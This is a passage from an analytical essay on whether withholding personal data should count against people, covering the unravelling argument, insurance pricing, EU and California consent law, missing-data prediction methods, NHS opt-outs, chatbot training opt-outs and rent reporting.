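The argument assumes that disclosure is free. If each driver would pay $150 a year to avoid being watched, the first three still share, but the $800 driver is better off staying silent and paying $900 than sharing at an effective cost of $950, so unravelling stops there. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011), which applies the argument to personal data, cites a study of eBay car auctions in which sellers posted photographs because doing so cost little, but disclosed less as the cost of disclosing rose. Peppet expects disclosure costs to protect people less as monitoring gets cheaper, but cheaper equipment doesn't change how much a person minds being monitored.

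The recipient must also be able to verify the data. Data from a car monitor can be verified, but a statement about how much someone drinks can't, because a heavy drinker can make the same statement as a light one. And the recipient must be able to tell that something is missing. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the best few. The buyer then assumes only that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one reported, which is a much milder conclusion.

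Another condition is that everyone knows the person has the data. In the standard illustration, a seller knows how many oranges are in a sealed crate and the buyer doesn't. But a seller who has never counted the oranges can't prove it, so the buyer can't tell ignorance from concealment. Peppet thinks this uncertainty will rarely protect consumers, because an insurer knows that its customers know how much junk food they eat. But people can know something without having a record of it. People without a smartwatch know how much they exercise but can't prove it, and the insurer's database may show the same blank for them as for someone who owns a watch and won't link it.

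Finally, the argument assumes that people stay silent only to hide bad news. Peppet describes a study of roughly 3,000 American college applicants who could choose whether to submit their SAT scores. The highest scorers sent theirs, but some in the middle did not. African-American and female applicants were more likely to withhold even reasonably good scores. The researchers suggest that these applicants may have regarded the test as biased. A college that treated a missing score as a low one would have underrated many of them.

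People also commonly withhold information out of fear or embarrassment. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* asked two groups of survey participants why they had kept things from their clinicians. The most common reason was not wanting to be judged or lectured (82% in one group and 64% in the other). That reason does carry some information, because people who expect a lecture usually have a behavior they think the clinician would criticize. But participants also often said they hadn't wanted to take up the clinician's time (45% and 36%), which reveals little about their health. *Systematic review of beliefs, behaviours and influencing factors associated with disclosure* found four studies in which people considered mental illness too personal to discuss at work.

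Such motives weaken the inference without removing it. Suppose there are 100 drivers, 20 at each of the five costs, and half of each group will never share because they value privacy, fear misuse or have no suitable phone. The other half share when it saves them money. The process stops with 70 silent drivers, whose average cost is $686. Silence is still weak evidence of higher cost, since the average for all 100 is $600. But an insurer that assumed every silent driver cost $1,000 would be wrong about 50 of the 70, and ten of the drivers paying $686 cost only $200.

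### How people and models judge a refusal

In experiments, people don't follow the theory closely. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many benefited from doing so, because receivers weren't suspicious enough of withheld information unless they received repeated feedback.

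John, Barasz and Norton (2016), in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, found harsher judgements in a different setting. Across seven experiments, people thought badly of those who chose to hide information, mainly because they trusted them less, and those who hid it didn't expect this reaction. According to Discover, participants acting as employers preferred a job candidate who admitted using drugs to one who left the question blank. The unravelling argument can't easily justify that preference, because the silent candidate may never have used drugs, so on that question alone a blank should be no worse than an admission. The participants apparently treated the refusal as evidence about the candidate's character.

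The two results are compatible because Jin and colleagues measured what people concluded about a missing fact, while John and colleagues measured what people thought of the person withholding it. The negative judgements in the second study arose when the person chose to withhold the fact.

A statistical model can penalise people for withholding data without any assumption about why they withheld it. If its training data show who shared, it can learn the average outcome for those who did not, which amounts to the repeated feedback that the receivers in the game lacked. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a health insurer that asks everyone for base features, such as age and state, and offers an optional fitness app. Smartwatch users tend to exercise more than other people, so choosing to connect one is evidence of fitness even before the insurer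 sees any health data. In the paper's tests on real datasets, the average prediction for non-sharers could be almost 20% worse than their base features justified.

### How volunteers put pressure on everyone else

Privacy law has mostly tried to give people control over their data. Peppet argues that this control can destroy privacy, because anyone who can release data can be pressured to do so. When Peppet wrote, the American insurer Progressive had about 10,000 customers whose driving it monitored in return for discounts of up to 25%. Such a scheme begins as a discount for volunteers, but once most careful drivers have joined, the insurer may treat staying out as an admission of bad driving. A manager at a company installing iris scanners in Leon, Mexico, made the same point approvingly, saying that opting out "puts more of a flag on you" than joining.

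One of Peppet's students described a classmate who was telling employers in interviews that she didn't want children in the next five years. Other women then had to say something similar or risk employers taking their silence as a sign that they planned to become pregnant.

A ban on asking wouldn't have helped the student, because the classmate volunteered the information. A ban on telling might have, but the US Constitution would rarely allow a law that forbids people to talk about themselves. Peppet therefore favours bans on using the information. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, for example, stops American health insurers from using genetic information against people, so people with good test results no longer get a lower price. Criminal courts apply the same idea to silence when a judge tells the jury not to hold it against defendants if they don't testify.

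Bans on using personal data are hard to pass because people whose data reflects well on them would lose the benefit of sharing it. Peppet expects careful drivers and healthy patients to side with insurers, turning a dispute between firms and consumers into one among consumers.

There is little evidence for complete unravelling. Peppet documents pressure to disclose but no market in which privacy has disappeared, and the conditions above give good reason to expect the process to stop partway. But stopping partway does little to help the people who are still withholding data. In the five-driver example with a $150 dislike of monitoring, the two holdouts pay $900 each.

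### The case for and against counting refusal

The best argument for using refusal as evidence is that it is often informative. If the 70 drivers who withheld data cost $686 on average and the insurer charges them only $600, it falls $6,000 short. If the 30 drivers who shared have to cover that, each pays an extra $200, although they did what the insurer asked and are cheaper to insure.

Fraud makes the argument stronger. Someone concealing income from a benefits office would decline an optional check of their bank account, so a check that people can refuse without consequence will miss most cheats. Peppet quotes the economist George Stigler's warning that making it harder to tell people apart also makes it a little easier to default on a loan or embezzle funds.

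On the other side, consent means little if refusing it costs money. A person who can't afford the higher price will share the data even if sharing is officially optional. The insurer can also use a refusal to guess what the person declined to reveal. Leemann and colleagues object to this as inferring private data without permission. If the guess is wrong, the person can correct it only by handing over the data, so a careful driver who values privacy must either give it up or pay more.

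The fraud argument is sound, but it supports making the data compulsory. If a benefits office can't decide a claim without knowing the applicant's income, then income should be a base feature that everyone must supply, offline if necessary. If an applicant leaves it out, the application is incomplete, and the office can ask for a payslip or an employer's letter instead of guessing.

The case against counting refusal is stronger when the data really are optional. An organisation that calls a question optional has promised people that they may leave it blank, and it breaks that promise if it uses the blank against them. Keeping the promise costs money, as with the $6,000, and an organisation that isn't willing to pay should say that the question is compulsory and defend asking it.

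### When a bonus is a penalty

The same prices can be described as a reward for sharing data or a penalty for refusing, so the many schemes presented as rewards don't necessarily avoid the problem. One insurer can advertise a price of $800 with $200 off for fitting a monitor, while another advertises $600 with a $200 surcharge for refusing. Customers of both pay $600 if they share and $800 if they don't.

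A better test compares what non-sharers pay with what they would pay if the scheme didn't exist, which in practice is the price their base features alone would justify. If they pay more than that, the scheme penalises them.

By this test, many bonuses are penalties, because other people have to pay for them. The five drivers cost $3,000 in total, or $600 each. Once the two best drivers pay only $200 and $400, the other three must pay $800 each to cover the remaining $2,400. Their combined increase of $600 equals what the two best drivers save.

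A bonus for sharing data is real when sharing creates a saving or the company pays for the bonus out of its profits. One Progressive customer said of its driving monitor, "Since I know I'm being watched, I'm on my best behavior." If monitored drivers crash less as a result, the insurer can pass on the savings without charging anyone else more. Monitoring creates no such saving if it only identifies drivers who were already cheap to insure.

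Insurance rules often let insurers reward people for sharing data but not charge them more for refusing. Leemann and colleagues note that many countries bar insurers from raising the base premium of people who withhold data. In the US, health premiums may vary only by location, age, tobacco use, plan category and coverage of dependants, though insurers may still reward people for joining optional programmes. These rules prevent an insurer from openly charging people more for refusing a fitness app, but may not prevent it from raising everyone's base premium and refunding the increase to those who use the app.

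### European law on consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats consent as free only if a person can refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". In 2020 guidance, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, gives the example of a clothes shop that emails general discounts to its subscribers and tailored ones to those who share their shopping preferences. A customer who withdraws consent goes back to the general discounts. The board doesn't count that as detriment, because the customer has lost only a permissible incentive. Its reasoning is close to the test above, since the customer still gets what any subscriber who doesn't share preferences gets.

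The hardest European cases concern "consent or pay", where a website lets users either accept tracking for advertising or pay for access without it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, the EU's Court of Justice held that users who refuse unnecessary data processing must be offered an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Alliance Digitale's *Position paper on the EDPB's ongoing work on 'Consent or Pay' Models* (2024), written for the digital advertising industry, relies on the ruling to argue that a choice between consenting and paying is lawful.

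The EDPB took a stricter line on large platforms in an April 2024 opinion. PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog* reports the board's view that a fee must not be so high that it pushes people into consenting, and that people who refuse should not suffer consequences such as exclusion from the service. Nordot quotes the board's advice that platforms which charge a fee should give "significant consideration" to also offering a free option without behavioural advertising. Such an option would remove the financial penalty for refusing, but the advice does not require it.

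The European Commission has gone further against Meta under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which applies only to the largest platforms. In April 2025 it fined the company €200 million over the version of consent or pay that ran from November 2023 to November 2024, according to RTÉ. According to the Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), Meta then committed to let users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data and sharing less data with less personalised advertising. heise online's *DMA* reports that the company kept its paid, ad-free subscription for people who don't want any tracking.

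Even when refusing to share data is free, it can take more effort than agreeing. *Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes how Meta presented an earlier less-personalised option in November 2024. The option came late in the sequence of screens, and the design and wording suggested that users could ignore the later steps. Someone who gave up partway hadn't really agreed to be tracked, just as a patient who never sees a renewal form hasn't agreed to lose cover.

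The rule for smaller companies is not yet settled. According to heise online's *Pay or OK*, German press associations oppose a mandatory free third option as an attack on their business model. They have a better case than Meta, because a reader who dislikes one newspaper's terms can usually read another, while someone who leaves Facebook may lose touch with friends. Newman (2025) reported that national authorities were to debate draft guidelines that October. In June 2026 the EDPB's *Consent* page still showed the 2024 opinion as the board's text on consent or pay.

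### California's exception for the value of data

The California Consumer Privacy Act forbids businesses to retaliate against people who use their rights under the act, such as the right to stop a company from selling their data. A business may not refuse them service, charge them more or give them lower quality. However, the act allows a difference in price or service that is reasonably related to the value of the person's data to the business. State regulations require a business that offers such a difference to estimate this value in good faith and explain its method.

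For advertising, the exception limits how much more a business can charge people who opt out. A shop that earns $5 a year from selling each customer's data could charge them $5 more, but it couldn't justify $50. The protection covers people who exercise a right under the act, but it doesn't clearly cover someone who never volunteered the data.

The exception is also a poor fit for pricing risk. A careful driver's data are valuable to an insurer mainly because they show that the driver is cheap to insure. A discount equal to that value would satisfy the principle and still set off the unravelling in the five-driver example. (Insurers in California must also follow separate rules on how they set prices.) To protect drivers who withhold data, a law would have to cap their price at what their base features justify, whatever the missing data would have been worth.

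## Prediction models that do not penalise non-disclosure

To apply such a cap, the insurer would have to calculate the price that a non-sharer's base features justify. An ordinary prediction model gets this price wrong because it also learns from who left out the optional data.

Much training software can't handle empty cells, so developers fill them with zero or the column's average. A flexible model can still pick out the filled cells, and therefore the customers who withheld data. If the model minimises squared error, its best prediction for any customer is the average outcome of everyone with the same inputs. For a customer who left a cell blank, that is the average for customers who left the same cell blank and whose other inputs match.

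Leemann and colleagues describe three invented customers of a health insurer, all in New South Wales on the basic plan. Two connected a fitness app, scored 87% and 92%, and cost $3,000 and $5,000 to treat. The third didn't connect it and cost $64,000. An ordinary model predicts $64,000 for the third customer, and for anyone else in the state who takes the basic plan without the app, however healthy they are. Deleting the column that records who shared app data doesn't help, because a blank in the score column still shows who didn't.

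The penalty disappears if people who withhold data cost the same on average as others with the same base features. This holds when data are missing at random, which is rare when people choose what to reveal.

### Protected user consent

Leemann and colleagues call their alternative protected user consent. Let $b$ be the base features, $z$ the optional value and $Y$ the outcome. The prediction is

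$$f = \begin{cases} E[Y \mid b] & \text{if the person withholds } z \\ E[Y \mid b, z, \text{shared}] & \text{if the person shares } z \end{cases}$$

The first line averages over everyone with the same base features, including those who shared. For the third customer, it gives ($3,000 + $5,000 + $64,000) / 3, or $24,000. The other two predictions stay at $3,000 and $5,000.

Under the rule, a model may be no more accurate about non-sharers than the best model that uses base features alone, since any extra accuracy would have to come from something these people didn't agree to reveal. Leemann and colleagues prove that no model within that limit has a lower expected error than theirs.

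To train such a model, the developer copies each sharer's row and removes the optional value from the copy:

| State and plan | Fitness score | Cost | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, basic | 87% | $3,000 | Original |
| New South Wales, basic | Blank | $3,000 | Copy |
| New South Wales, basic | 92% | $5,000 | Original |
| New South Wales, basic | Blank | $5,000 | Copy |
| New South Wales, basic | Blank | $64,000 | Original |

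The three rows with a blank now average $24,000, so ordinary training software produces the protected prediction without modification. The step works with any type of model because it changes only the data.

Copying takes much more computation when there are several optional items. A customer who shares five needs 32 versions of their row, one for each combination of items kept and removed. A method that needs less computation draws that customer's row 32 times as often as the row of someone who shared nothing, then removes each shared value with a probability of one half. Someone who shares only some items gets a prediction based on everyone who shared at least those items.

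Existing fairness rules don't achieve the same result. A rule that requires equal error rates for sharers and non-sharers would make the sharers' predictions less accurate, even though they shared their data to get more accurate ones. Another rule requires the same average prediction for sharers and non-sharers with the same base features. If the two sharers keep their accurate predictions, the prediction for the third customer, who did not share, becomes $4,000, which is $60,000 too low.

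### Who pays the difference

Here are each model's predictions for the three customers. The last column is the sum of the squared errors, with costs in thousands of dollars.

| Model | Predictions | Total | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3,000, $5,000, $64,000 | $72,000 | 0 |
| Base features only | $24,000 each | $72,000 | 2,402 |
| Protected | $3,000, $5,000, $24,000 | $32,000 | 1,600 |

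The protected model's squared error is a third lower than that of the model that uses only base features. Leemann and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, protection never makes the error higher than it would be without the optional data. This guarantee doesn't extend to revenue, and an insurer that charged each customer the protected prediction would collect $32,000 and pay out $72,000.

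The insurer can't recover the missing $40,000 from the non-sharer without undoing the protection. It could charge the sharers more, but then they would have to pay $48,000 between them, or $24,000 each on average, which is what they would have paid without the app. The same is true whatever the numbers. Suppose a fraction $s$ of customers share and pay an average of $\bar{p}$, the rest pay the overall average cost $m$, and premiums must cover costs. Then

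$$s\bar{p} + (1-s)m = m, \quad \text{so} \quad \bar{p} = m$$

If non-sharers are fully protected, no money is left to give sharers a discount on average. The company would have to fund one from outside the premiums, as with the real bonuses described earlier, or by charging more to customers with different base features. It could also raise some sharers' prices and lower others', but any sharer whose price rose above $m$ would do better to stop sharing.

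Leemann and colleagues consider customers who share data only when it lowers their price. They prove that the protected model is still the most accurate one available, provided the insurer charges non-sharers the base-feature price. In the earlier example of five drivers, non-sharers would pay $600. The $200 and $400 drivers would share, the other three would have no reason to, and the unravelling would stop after one round. The insurer would collect $2,400 but face costs of $3,000.

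The shortfall arises because non-sharers in these examples cost more than average. Where they cost less than average, the protected model charges them more than an ordinary model would, because it ignores any link between withholding data and cost, whether that link would raise or lower the charge.

### Results on real data

One of the paper's tests used COMPAS, a set of records on American criminal defendants that researchers often use to test predictions of reoffending. The optional item was the number of previous offences.

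| COMPAS | Base features only | Ordinary model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sharers given a favourable prediction | 51.2% | 32.9% | 51.3% |
| Errors among non-sharers | 44.5% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Errors among everyone, strategic withholding | 42.9% | 36.7% | 40.9% |
| Errors among everyone, five optional items | 40.8% | 36.9% | 37.2% |

The ordinary model made three fewer errors per hundred non-sharers than the model that protected them, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the ordinary model.

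Across the whole population, the protected model achieved about a third of the ordinary model's improvement over base features when people withheld data only when doing so helped them, and about nine-tenths in the separate test with five optional items. The pattern for non-sharers also appeared in diabetes data, where favourable predictions fell from 60.3% to 45.2% under the ordinary model but were 61.2% under the protected one.

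These tests show that the method works as designed, but they give little evidence of how large the penalty is in practice. No defendant in the COMPAS data withheld anything. The researchers deleted values at random, with a probability that depended on the value itself, and a different formula would have produced a different gap. Two of the eight real datasets already had missing values, but they concerned horses with colic and a water treatment plant, so none of those values were missing because a person had refused consent.

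### When a gap should count

Ignoring missing data can be dangerous in medicine. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of a model that estimates the chance of a severe brain injury, partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer the question, so a missing answer is evidence of the injury. A model that disregarded it would underestimate the risk for patients who most need a scan.

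Catoire and colleagues distinguish two quantities a model might estimate. The first is the probability of the outcome given the recorded values, $P(Y \mid X_{\text{obs}})$. The second also conditions on which values are missing, $P(Y \mid X_{\text{obs}}, M)$. Protected user consent uses the first for non-sharers, while a doctor treating an accident victim wants the second.

The second is also easier to estimate. With enough data, a developer can estimate it correctly whatever the reason for the gaps, for instance by training a separate model for each pattern of missing answers. The first may be impossible to estimate when people withhold values because of what those values are. Protected user consent mostly avoids this difficulty because everyone supplies the base features, so $E[Y \mid b]$ is a simple average over complete records. Still, because the second is easier to estimate, a developer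 who pursues accuracy with standard methods will usually end up with a model that uses the fact that an answer is missing.

Some developers deliberately use the fact that a value is missing. *ITU-DESC* (2026) is a dementia risk score built on data from 500,410 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Of its 38 predictors, only age was recorded for everyone, and the researchers tested whether a missing value for each of the other 37 was associated with later dementia.

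A patient who is too confused to answer and one who would rather not answer can leave the same blank on a form. A hospital that wants to use the first kind of blank in prediction and respect the patient's choice in the second has to record them differently, with one code for "unable to answer" and another for "declined".

### When people hide bad results

Protected user consent lets people gain by hiding unfavourable data. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) aims to prevent this. Its example is a college that requires a score from at least one of the two main American admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Some applicants take both tests and report only the better result, and the college can't tell them from applicants who took only one.

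Suppose the college wants to accept applicants whose only score is a high ACT and reject those with a high ACT and a low SAT. It can't do both, because the second group will withhold their SAT scores and look like the first. In the paper's example, the college makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting both groups. Honest applicants with only a high ACT score are therefore rejected because others could hide a low SAT score.

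Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if nobody can get a better decision by withholding information. One of their methods adapts logistic regression, which multiplies each of an applicant's features by a weight and adds up the results. The adapted version allows no negative features or weights and counts a missing feature as zero, so leaving something out can never raise the total. A blank therefore counts the same as the lowest possible value, much as in the unravelling argument.

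The researchers tested their methods on credit applications from four countries after deleting a fifth of the values at random. On the Taiwanese data, ordinary logistic regression with imputation was 69.7% accurate when applicants reported everything they had, but only 50.1% accurate when they hid whatever hurt them, which was no better than chance on that test. The truthful version was 66.7% accurate in both cases, 3 points below the ordinary model when applicants reported everything and 16.6 points above it when they hid unfavourable data.

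The paper acknowledges that its methods may hurt people with more missing data, and compares them to immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history. It calls this "to some extent inevitable", because if the system accepted people who didn't supply a feature, everyone could be accepted by withholding it.

Leemann and colleagues object that such a model treats everyone who withholds a feature as if they had the worst possible value. They argue that an organisation that wants this should make the feature compulsory. The college can't make SAT scores compulsory, because some applicants never sat the test. It could do better than either method by asking the testing company whether a score exists, because it could then distinguish applicants who never sat the test from those withholding a score.

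### Showing people what they would gain

Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) raise a different problem in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, which is that personal data sometimes make a prediction worse for the person who supplies them. In their example, a model that uses age and sex makes 24 errors on 101 people, while a generic model that uses neither makes 50. But all 24 errors fall on older women, for whom the generic model made none.

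Their participatory systems let people choose, at the moment of prediction, whether to share their information. People see the expected gain in accuracy before deciding, and those who opt out get the generic model. If the older women opt out and the groups that benefit opt in, the errors in the illustration fall to zero. The software also stops requesting information that doesn't reliably improve its predictions.

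Joren and colleagues used six clinical tasks to test prediction models that let people opt out of giving personal data. For predicting sleep apnoea, the error rate fell from 29.1% with an ordinary personalised model to 28.9% when people could opt out, and to 24.1% when the system could also choose among several models. Most of the improvement came from choosing among models. Their best systems had the lowest overall error on all six tasks.

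Imputation was a poor substitute because it lets people opt out but then guesses the answer they withheld. People placed in the wrong group can get worse predictions than the generic model would give them. In one task, predicting deaths in intensive care from HIV status, age and other data, the error rate of one personalised model rose from 20.7% to 29.4% when the software guessed both HIV status and age.

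The guarantee suits medicine better than insurance, because it assumes that people want accurate predictions. An insurance customer with expensive health problems may prefer an inaccurate prediction. Joren and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for example when a risk score affects who receives an organ transplant. They simulated people's choices instead of observing them, so the tests don't show whether real patients would understand the displayed gains.

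A more recent approach aims to make models less reliant on optional answers. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, add a penalty during training whenever a model relies on a missing value. A decision tree trained this way can use a different variable when an answer is likely to be blank. In their tests, accuracy stayed competitive with that of ordinary models. A model that seldom uses an optional answer has less opportunity to learn from its absence, but unlike protected user consent, this method doesn't prevent the model from doing so.

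### Models trained only on people who share

None of these protections works properly if non-sharers are missing from the training data. The protected estimate of $24,000 would fall to $4,000 if the insurer deleted the third customer's row because that customer had refused to share. The customer might welcome the lower price, but a hospital that used the same model to plan care would set aside $4,000 for a patient whose care costs $64,000.

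*The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) found that deleting incomplete rows gave higher average fairness than filling gaps from similar rows or with the most common value. This is a weak reason to delete the rows of people who withhold data, because the developer would then know even less about them.

The best evidence on who drops out of training data comes from English health records. Patients can stop the NHS from using their confidential records for research and planning without affecting their own care. In spring 2021 the government announced a central database of family doctors' records, and campaigners urged people to opt out. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1.34 million people opted out in about a month, which raised the share of patients opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%. By January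 2024 it was 5.40%.

Opt-out rates varied with patients' age, sex and area. At the end of June 2021, 6.4% of people in their thirties had opted out, compared with 2.8% of those aged 90 or over. The rate was 5.5% for women and 4.4% for men. It ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, with no clear relation to how deprived an area was. An earlier paper, *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data*, also found higher rates among particular groups of hospital patients.

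An opt-out rate of about 5% has little effect on prevalence estimates for common conditions but can distort those for rare ones. For a disease found in 1% of the remaining records, the true rate is 0.95% if none of the missing 5.4% of patients has it and 6.3% if all of them do. For a condition found in 30% of the remaining records, the limits are 28.4% and 33.8%. The upper limits are very pessimistic, but calculating them requires no assumptions about who opted out. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) suggests reporting such intervals when auditors use applicants' volunteered data to check hiring software for bias.

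Tazare and colleagues showed that if people with anxiety and people with a rare cancer are both more likely to opt out, the two conditions can appear linked in the remaining records when they are not. They used simulated patients because the real effect can't be calculated without the missing records.

*National data opt out programme*, a study of English maternity statistics by Tazare and colleagues, explains that imputation can't correct for opt-outs because each one removes the patient's whole record. Researchers could give more weight to the remaining patients who resemble the missing ones, but they would need detailed figures on who opted out. The study had only separate figures for age, sex and region, and none on patients' illnesses.

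An opt-out doesn't always reflect the person's own decision. Tazare and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a few practices had opted patients out by default. Websites can also opt out, by telling programs that collect text for AI training to stay away, but *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) points out that this setting may come from the company hosting the site, not its owner. Sites that refuse a collecting program are missing from every dataset built from what it collects, so studies based on those datasets probably underestimate how often sites refuse.

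*Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) explains that patients' absence from the data harms a model only if including them would have changed its decision boundary, the line between one decision and another. A developer can't rule this out without some information about the absent patients.

One solution is to stop asking for consent. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses hospitals that withhold a risk score from some patients so that they can later retrain the model on outcomes the score hasn't influenced. The paper argues that these patients must be a random sample, and that asking their permission would very probably bias it. This demands a lot of the patients, who may receive worse care as a result. Joren and colleagues prefer two separate requests, one for data to improve the person's own prediction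 and another for data to improve the system. The second request would still produce a self-selected sample, so it reduces the conflict between consent and representative data without removing it.

The evidence on chatbots shows who is missing from the training data, but not how much their absence matters. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI and Microsoft may train on people's chats unless they opt out, while Google and Meta offered no clear way to opt out. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) reports that Anthropic, which used to train only on the chats of people who had opted in, switched to an opt-out in September 2025. Because many people never change the setting, such a switch changes whose conversations are used to train the next model even if nobody's preferences change.

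Those who remain in the data are not necessarily the better-off. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, argues that people in developing countries who rely on free chatbots for services such as translation in effect give up their language data in exchange. Ratings come from an even more selective group, because people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down tend to be very satisfied or very dissatisfied. In simulations by *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), the plain average of these ratings was 25 to 43 percentage points away from the system's true quality. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it relied on prior estimates of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond.

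It is not known whether chatbots work less well for people who opt out of training. Finding out would require a sample of their conversations. According to data notes attributed to OpenAI, the company studies ChatGPT use with a sample of 1.8 million conversations that excludes these users.

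## The case for and against collecting more data on unseen people

When a system fails people it has no data on, collecting data helps them only if the missing data caused the failure, more data would let the system serve them, and the service is worth being recorded for. All three may be true for a tenant who has paid rent on time for years but whose payments don't appear in a credit file. For other people, at least one is false, and collecting more data can leave them worse off.

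### Whether missing data caused the failure

An American tenant who has paid the rent on time for ten years has shown much the same reliability as a homeowner with a mortgage, but credit bureaus have traditionally received only the homeowner's payments. Tucker points out that this omission affects non-white and poorer households more, because white and better-off households are more likely to own their homes. It can also leave people without a credit score, as Toh (2026) explains in *Building Credit with Rent Data*. A FICO score, one of the two main kinds, requires an account at least six months old with activity in the past six months. Many tenants who have never borrowed would meet that minimum if their rent counted.

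Sometimes, though, the useful data are already on file and the system makes poor use of them. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) combined credit files with bank-account records to predict who would repay. With credit files alone and a standard statistical method, a cautious lender would approve 65.2% of the people in the sample. Adding the bank records raised approvals by 0.5 percentage points, while switching to machine learning without adding data raised them by 2.5 points. However, no model can predict repayment from an empty file, and the sample had too few people with little or no credit history to measure how much bank records would help them.

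The self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had detected her in time, so missing data did not cause that crash either. Within days, BikeBiz's *All cyclists will need to fit detection beacons says cycle industry boss* used her death to illustrate how hard it is for self-driving cars to spot people. But even a beacon identifying her as a pedestrian might not have saved her, because the software did not account for pedestrians crossing there.

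### What rent and bank records add

*Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters* (Harati, 2025) summarises the best evidence that rent data help, which is a randomised trial by the Urban Institute, an American research organisation. The trial recruited 269 tenants of subsidised housing and compared those whose rent was reported to the credit bureaus with those whose rent was not yet reported. Reporting raised the chance of having a credit score by 12 percentage points. The trial was small and overlapped with pandemic help for tenants, but the direction of the effect is believable because reporting rent adds an account to an empty credit file.

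Having a credit score does not guarantee a loan. *Even the Catch-22s Come with Catch-22s* (2022), by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reviews pilot studies of rent reporting that found average gains of 10 to 60 points. Even in the study with the 60-point gain, only 12% of people moved into a higher score band. Tenants may also have to pay for the reporting, often $7 to $9 a month.

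The trial reported a tenant's rent to the bureaus only when it was paid or the tenant was in good standing. "Full-file" reporting also includes late payments, and Toh's figures show who it would hurt. The figures come from a 2024 Federal Reserve survey and use people's own estimates of their credit scores as a stand-in for their credit files.

| Renters | Low or no score, rent never late | Low or no score, rent sometimes late |
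|---|---|---|
| All | 43% | 17% |
| With unmet credit needs | 48% | 31% |
| Without unmet credit needs | 40% | 9% |

People have unmet credit needs if a lender turned them down or gave them less than they asked for, if they wanted credit but didn't apply, or if they used alternatives to mainstream lenders. These people have the most to gain from a better score. But among those with unmet needs and a low score or none, about four in ten had paid late, compared with fewer than two in ten of the others. Full-file reporting would therefore do the most damage in the group that rent reporting is supposed to help.

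The damage can go beyond credit, because landlords read credit files too. According to NCLC, many refuse anyone with a record of late rent, which can stay on file for seven years. A lawyer who volunteered at a homeless shelter told the group that at least six of the ten or so residents the lawyer had met were there solely because of a rent-related credit record, although they earned enough to pay a market rent. This account shows that a record meant to help people get a loan can leave them without a home, but not how common the problem is, because people who seek out a lawyer at a shelter are not a representative sample. In Harlem, a landlord used rent reporting against tenants who had exercised their legal right to withhold rent over rats, broken lifts and cuts to the heating.

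Reporting only on-time payments is much safer, but a landlord who sees a month with no entry may assume the tenant missed the payment. This is the unravelling argument again. NCLC prefers that mortgage lenders look at bank-account records, which require the customer's permission and carry no monthly fee. A month without a rent payment is also more ambiguous in bank records, since the tenant may have paid in cash. NCLC is right about the risk to tenants, but bank records reveal far more than a rent history does, including where people shop and which clinics they pay. They also do little for someone who earns and spends in cash.

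### Beacons for pedestrians and cyclists

The case for more data is stronger at a blind corner. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) explains that radio communication, unlike cameras, radar and lidar, doesn't need a clear line of sight. If a cyclist's beacon or a pedestrian's phone broadcasts its position, a car can start braking before its own sensors can detect the person.

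A good share of crashes involve people who were hidden from view. DEKRA's *V2X technology on the road* cites an analysis by Continental, a car-parts supplier, of German crashes from 2005 to 2020. Something had blocked the view of 37% of the pedestrians who were crossing roads and 30% of the cyclists who were crossing intersections. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) simulated a cyclist entering an intersection while hidden by a wall. A car relying on its own sensors could detect the cyclist in only 5% of the frames, mostly just before impact, and avoided about a third of the crashes. Retraining the detector would not solve this problem, because the wall blocks the car's sensors.

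Phones are the cheapest beacons because most people already carry one, but phones don't measure their own position accurately enough. *Assessing Localization Technologies for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance* (Varughese, Gorospe and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of measuring the distance between a small moving robot and a fixed "pedestrian" position as the robot drove past. The table gives the range of typical errors over four runs in each place.

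| Method | Open area | Beside a building | Under a roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone location | 1.6–14.7 m | 17.3–21.0 m | 20.1–22.2 m |
| Bluetooth 6.0 | 0.7–1.5 m | 1.4–2.8 m | 2.0–6.5 m |
| Ultra-wideband radio | 0.2–0.3 m | 0.4–2.0 m | 0.5–1.0 m |

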